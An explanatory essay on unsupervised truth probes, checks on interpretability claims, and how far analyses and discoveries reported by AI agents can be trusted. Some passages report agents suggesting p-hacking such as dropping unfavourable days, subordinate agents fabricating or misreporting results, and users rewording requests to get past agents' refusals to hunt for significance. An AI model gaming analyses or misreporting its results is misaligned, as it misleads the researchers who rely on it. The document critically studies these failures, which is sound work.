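The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two versions give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Reversing the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9 also gives 0.01, so the loss can't determine which side of the probe means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the more accurate reading, and they also described a way to choose without labels.

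Across ten datasets, excluding one model that had trained on most of them, the unsupervised probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for supervised probes. Another test used a prompt full of wrongly answered questions. One model copied the pattern, and the accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the unsupervised probe's accuracy stayed at about 83%.

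### Arbitrary features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Let h be any rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0, such as whether the question contains the letter k. Set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term becomes [h − h]² = 0 and the second becomes min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, so the probe has the lowest possible loss. With 1,000 questions, all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers achieve this minimum.

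The proof allows any probe, whereas Burns and colleagues used probes that are simple functions of the activations. In practice, these probes can find only features that the model already encodes. But a model encodes many features besides truth, and the experiments show that the probes sometimes find one of those instead.

Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that unsupervised probes were meant to sort into positive and negative. The probes' accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", some perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly positive or negative opinion from an expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion.

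K-means and principal components made the same mistakes, because all these methods find whatever varies most, just as the doctor's k-means grouped patients by weight once she had changed the units of blood sugar. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) traced the problem in contrast-consistent search to the confidence term. A probe can be confident only along directions in which the activations are spread out, so this term steers it towards the most prominent differences.

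They replaced the two terms with a single requirement, that x⁺ + x⁻ should vary little along the chosen direction compared with the activations themselves. An exact calculation finds the best direction, so the result no longer depends on a random start. Accuracy was about the same. The original method had been right 99% of the time on statements about cities but only 54% on one test of logical inference, and on some datasets its accuracy varied by more than ten points between runs.

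### Label-free methods in 2026

Newer methods look for richer kinds of agreement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On small training sets, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct ones. The paper also includes a task that was impossible for the method, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. As expected, the method did no better than chance, since it can only bring out distinctions that are already natural to the model.

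Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods under less convenient conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, including methods that train on easy labelled questions in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. None was reliable under all of these conditions.

When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. Nearly all the methods sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. The methods were also about as confident on questions of political value, which have no correct answer, as on arithmetic.

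Another test involved malicious computer commands. When nearly all the training examples were safe, as they would be in practice, no method that relied on those examples scored above 0.75, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 on a large model but 0.67 on a smaller one.

Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had the correct answers. But people who need such a method, for instance to detect AI wrongdoing they can't recognise themselves, have no answers to check it against, so it could fail without anyone noticing.

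Labels don't always solve the problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a truth probe can fail even when a linear rule could read the truth from the activations, because the probe was fitted on examples in which the true answer and the answer the context prescribes can't be told apart. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) approaches honesty through training instead. It shows that developers who provide correct feedback can, in certain circumstances, give an AI an incentive to report its beliefs, but this requires someone to know what the correct feedback is.

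### Evidence for a claimed feature

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain direction in a model stands for "fever". Interpretable examples and a good benchmark score are weak support, since random baselines have both. Changing the model is a stronger test. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the chatbot kept bringing up the bridge in its answers. This shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but not that the model normally relies on that feature. The researcher should also remove the "fever" direction and check whether answers about fever get worse while other answers don't, and whether removing a random direction of similar strength does less damage.

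Planted features test the method that found the direction. If the method can't recover known directions from artificial data, or if a random word such as "Banana" interferes with it, its findings on real data deserve less trust. But a method that does well on artificial data may still fail on real models. TopK autoencoders recovered nearly all the planted directions in the simplest case, but on Gemma-2-2B their frozen versions still performed nearly as well as the trained one.

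*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) combined several of these tests on neural networks that solve equations from physics. The researchers could compute each term of an equation separately, so they knew what the networks should represent. Their baseline was untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. In a network trained on Burgers' equation, a standard model of shock waves, a linear probe recovered the diffusion term with an R² of 0.66, while 95% of the baseline networks scored below 0.08.

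They wrote down five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and all five held. Networks that had failed to solve their equation lacked the structure. Removing a feature also changed the solution mostly where the feature's concept was large. In the last layer this follows from the arithmetic, because the output there is a weighted sum, so only the removals in earlier layers are informative.

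The best of this evidence came from supervised probes that used the terms of the equations as labels. No equation lists the concepts a language model must represent, but a researcher can still write down, before looking, which new texts should activate the "fever" direction and which answers should change when she removes it.

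## How far can patterns reported by AI analysts be trusted?

A clustering method returns groups of cases, and until recently a person had to read the cases to describe each group. Language models now write these descriptions, propose hypotheses, and carry out whole analyses and report the results. The limits of clusterings, p-values and held-out tests still apply, but the models describe poor results as clearly as good ones.

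### Clusters that a language model names

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, uses a system called Clio to learn what people do with Claude without employees reading their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, for example of the task the user wanted done.
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
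3. K-means groups the lists.
4. A language model reads sample conversations from each group and writes a title and a description.
5. K-means and a language model arrange the groups, which can run into the thousands, in a hierarchy that analysts browse as a tree or a flat map.

To protect privacy, Clio drops any group that comes from only a few accounts, so it can't report very rare uses. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

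The developers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations. They divided a list of broad categories into narrower ones and had conversations written for each. Clio put 94% of the conversations in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing, and was about as accurate in different languages. This is good evidence that its totals for broad categories are roughly right.

The score is weaker evidence for the narrow groups, which make up most of what an analyst sees. If k-means split the cooking conversations into ten arbitrary groups, every group would still count as cooking, and the score wouldn't change. The artificial conversations were also built to fall into distinct categories, whereas real requests may overlap.

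Step 4 gives a title even to an arbitrary piece. Suppose that out of 100,000 conversations, one group of 500 gets the title "Planning quick weeknight dinners", and the title fits 90% of its members. The title will look right to anyone who reads a few of them. But if it also fits 4% of the conversations outside the group, that is 3,980 more requests for quick dinners, and the group holds only about a tenth of the total. An analyst who reported that 0.5% of conversations are about quick dinners would underestimate the share by a factor of about nine.

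She can find this out by giving a second reader conversations from inside and outside the group and asking which ones fit the title, as in the interpretability test for autoencoder features. A group can pass this test without being a natural one. For example, "requests of under thirty words" would pass easily.

Sometimes the boundary of a group matters little. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam, and the company then banned the accounts. Investigators needed the group only to find the accounts, because they could then examine the accounts' behaviour directly.

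### What topic models showed in 2009

Researchers had met this problem with topic models, an older technique that describes each document as a mixture of topics. A topic is a list of words with probabilities. Since a topic model assigns probabilities to text, analysts could score it on held-out text, and many took a better score to mean better topics.

Jonathan Chang and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of the topics found by topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). They showed people a topic's five most probable words mixed with one word that didn't belong, and asked them to find the intruder. "Goalkeeper" is easy to spot in "flour, oven, goalkeeper, butter, sugar, dough", but if the topic's words seem unrelated, people can only guess. Models that predicted held-out text better did not have clearer topics, and some had less clear ones, so a model can predict words well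 using combinations that mean nothing to a reader.

Analysts then replaced the human judges with automatic scores of how often a topic's words occur together. In 2021 Alexander Hoyle and colleagues found that one model could score higher than another when people saw no difference between them. Their 2025 paper *ProxAnn* uses a test much like the one for Clio's titles. A person or a language model reads some documents from a group, names the category, and then applies it to other documents. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. This makes it practical to check every group, though it seems wise to use a different model from the one that wrote the titles, in case the same model would misread the documents the same way twice.

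### Hypotheses tested on new texts

Sparse autoencoders can also suggest concepts that may predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. In 2025 Rajiv Movva and colleagues published a method that turns these suggestions into sentences and then tests them. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) sets out the three steps that produce the hypotheses, and the fourth step below tests them:

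1. A sparse autoencoder turns each text into a short list of active features.
2. A statistical model such as the LASSO picks the features that best predict the outcome.
3. A language model compares texts that strongly activate a feature with texts that don't, and describes the difference in a sentence.
4. A language model reads held-out texts and marks which of them fit the sentence, and the researcher tests whether the marks predict the outcome.

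*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the features the method found included mentions of surprise or shock, which predicted more engagement with news, and mentions of food safety problems, which predicted lower restaurant ratings. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) reports that the method's hypotheses did better than those from asking a language model directly, topic models or counting phrases. On real datasets, about twice as many were statistically significant.

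The fourth step tests the sentence itself. If the language model misdescribed a feature in step 3, the marks won't match the feature, and the hypothesis will probably fail on the new texts. Clio has no such test for a weak group with a fluent title. The researcher also knows how many sentences she is testing, so she can correct for that number. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes testing hypotheses at the same large scale as the software generates them.

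A sentence that passes is good evidence of an association in the population the texts came from. The list of sentences is less reliable than any one of them, because the LASSO can choose different variables in different samples, so a sentence missing from the list may matter as much as those on it. The marks also depend on how the model interprets the texts. If it marks "surprise" whenever a text contains an exclamation mark, the association is with exclamation marks rather than surprise.

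The test also doesn't show that adding surprise to a headline would bring more clicks. Headlines about celebrities may mention surprise more often and get more clicks because of the celebrities. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* partly addresses this by including known variables, such as the article's subject, in step 2, so that the method picks only features that improve the prediction beyond those variables. Unrecorded variables can still make the results misleading.

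### Agents that choose their own analysis

In the method above, the researcher fixes the steps before she sees any results, whereas an AI agent that runs a whole analysis makes its choices as it goes. The agent faces the same forking paths as a human analyst but can explore many more of them in an hour.

Companies test changes to their websites by showing two versions to different users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps employees analyse these experiments. In some sessions it recommended ways to get a significant result, such as removing data from unfavourable days. Some employees asked for this almost openly, for example by asking whether the result was significant in any seven-day period.

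Suppose an experiment runs for 14 days and the new version makes no difference. If the analyst drops the three days on which the new version did worst and tests the other 11 as if they were the whole experiment, the chance that it looks significantly better rises from 2.5% to about 19%.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested the effect of instructions by having two agents choose, among defensible analyses, the result that best matched a hypothesis. In 5 of 20 runs, one agent counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two coefficients was significant, compared with 1 of 20 runs under the default instructions. This rule gives the hypothesis two chances to pass without changing the significance threshold. The evidence is weak, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time even if the instruction had no effect.

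Agents working on their own may behave better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers had agents produce two machine-learning papers, then read the raw model calls and all the code. They found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although 7 of 11 people had expected them to cherry-pick. Subordinate agents made up or misreported results five times, but the agent in charge, which had orders to double-check their work, caught all five cases.

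Two papers are too few to estimate a general rate. But nobody was pressing these agents for a positive result, whereas the website employees wanted one. Instructions to be careful probably help when the user wants a careful answer, but a determined user can get around them. Asher and colleagues found in 2026 that rewording a request can get past coding agents' refusals to hunt for statistically significant results.

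An agent can also make mistakes when retrieving data, before any statistical analysis begins. Luebbert, in *agents in biology*, describes a test in which six AI systems retrieved virus sequences from a public database, and their results were compared with answers that people had verified by hand. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. For one question about Ebola, the correct number of sequences was 266, but one model returned 106, 15 and 5 on three tries. A family tree built from the correct sequences dates the common ancestor of the 2014 outbreak to January 2014. One of the model's sets gave a date of 1922, an obvious error, and another gave April 2014, which is wrong but plausible.

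Giving the agents a fixed program for the retrieval raised all their scores above 90%, and the best to 99.7%. Without the program, newer models did much better than older ones.

### Records and replays

People can't list every comparison they looked at, but software can record every analysis an agent runs. The team behind the website experiments now audits finished sessions for searches across measures or time periods, exclusions made after seeing the results, and experiments extended after a look at the data. A full record also gives an analyst the number of tests run, which she needs to correct for multiple testing.

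A record of what an agent did doesn't show what it would have done with other data, and a valid p-value depends on that. Unlike a human analyst, an agent can be rerun to find out. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes replaying the agent, along with its analysis, on many random subsamples of the data. The replays show how much more likely the agent is to report an analysis when the result looks favourable, and the researcher corrects for this.

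Suppose that in replays of a drug trial, an agent reports the comparison among women 90% of the time when it is significant and 10% of the time when it isn't. If the drug does nothing, the comparison is significant in 5% of datasets. The agent therefore reports a significant result in 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of datasets and a non-significant one in 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%. So 4.5 / 14 = 32% of the comparisons it reports are significant, even though the drug does nothing.

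*Inference after coding agents* concludes that an agent's own caution is useful but can't provide a statistical guarantee. Replaying seems a better basis for one, but it covers only the choices the researcher replays. If the researcher rewords the question until the agent gives a pleasing answer, and then replays only the last version, the correction will be too small.

### An enzyme system in the DNA of viruses

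The most disputed recent finding by AI analysts comes from biology and doesn't depend on a p-value. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a previously undescribed enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, all at Anthropic, report the work in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Its gene lies near a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. The row resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing.

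*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents had one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. They worked for 21.5 hours in 949 sessions, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to read. One agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It then counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

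Chance can't explain this pattern, even though a search this large would normally turn up many flukes. Two random stretches of 200 DNA letters agree at 70% or more of their positions less than once in 10³⁸ comparisons, so even trillions of comparisons wouldn't produce one such match. But cells sometimes duplicate DNA by accident when they copy it, and a repeat that arose this way may do nothing. Laboratory experiments are needed to find out whether the repeats have a function.

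| Claim | Evidence so far | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats exist | the DNA sequences themselves | a recount by anyone with the sequences |
| Infected cells copy the repeats into RNA | laboratory tests, and published data in which these RNAs made up as much as 8% of a phage's RNA | the same measurement in other phages |
| The enzyme acts on these RNAs | none, and the researchers have not yet shown that the enzyme is active | supplying the purified enzyme with the RNAs and looking for DNA copies |
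| The system helps the virus | none | deleting it and comparing the viruses |
| People could edit genes with it | a resemblance to systems that cut, copy or paste DNA | changing DNA at a chosen place |

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), which the company updated on October 28, still describes the function as unknown.

Neither the search nor the lab work can establish whether the finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and knew of the repeats more than a year earlier, but had not published. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that his team had shared unpublished information with Claude, and that he worries it was used to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users'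 transcripts and knew of no earlier publication. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, but thinks people directed the search more than "autonomous discovery" implies.

An agent that searches the literature can establish only that nobody has published a finding. According to Anthropic's report, the search ran without human intervention, but Anthropic's scientists directed the analysis that followed.

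Even if everything in the announcement is correct, one striking success doesn't show how often such reports are right. Somebody would have to follow up all 19 to find that out.

### When software can check every candidate

The Anthropic article *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most recent discoveries by AI have come in fields where checking is fairly quick. In mathematics, agents have been solving several of Paul Erdős's open problems each month. A small program checks every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and it will reject every wrong proof, even if an agent tries a million.

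Some false candidates pass a significance test, so a longer search can make the findings less reliable. The analyst in the earlier example tested 100 possible relationships, 10 of them real, and could expect 8 true findings and 4.5 false ones. Suppose an agent then tests 9,900 less promising ideas with the same error rates, and another 10 of these are true. This adds 8 true findings and about 495 false ones, and the share of findings that are true falls from 64% to 3%. If the check made no errors, she would have 20 true findings and no false ones.

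Protein design lies in between. *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, from The Next Web, reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets, and two outside firms made and tested them. Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, depending on the set-up, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field, and Claude succeeded on 14 of the targets. Most designs failed, but this did little harm because the laboratory tests identified the failures. Each round of testing takes weeks, so a laboratory can check far fewer candidates than a computer can.

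*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that an AI agent analysing an existing dataset can try different models and tests very quickly but often can't run the experiment that would show which of them is right. The paper warns that such agents may produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them. It proposes a standard for reporting and review that would make researchers try harder to refute their own results.

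With a formal proof, people only need to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose somebody formalises the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The statement is then easy to prove, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The proof checker would correctly accept the proof, but the conjecture would still be open.
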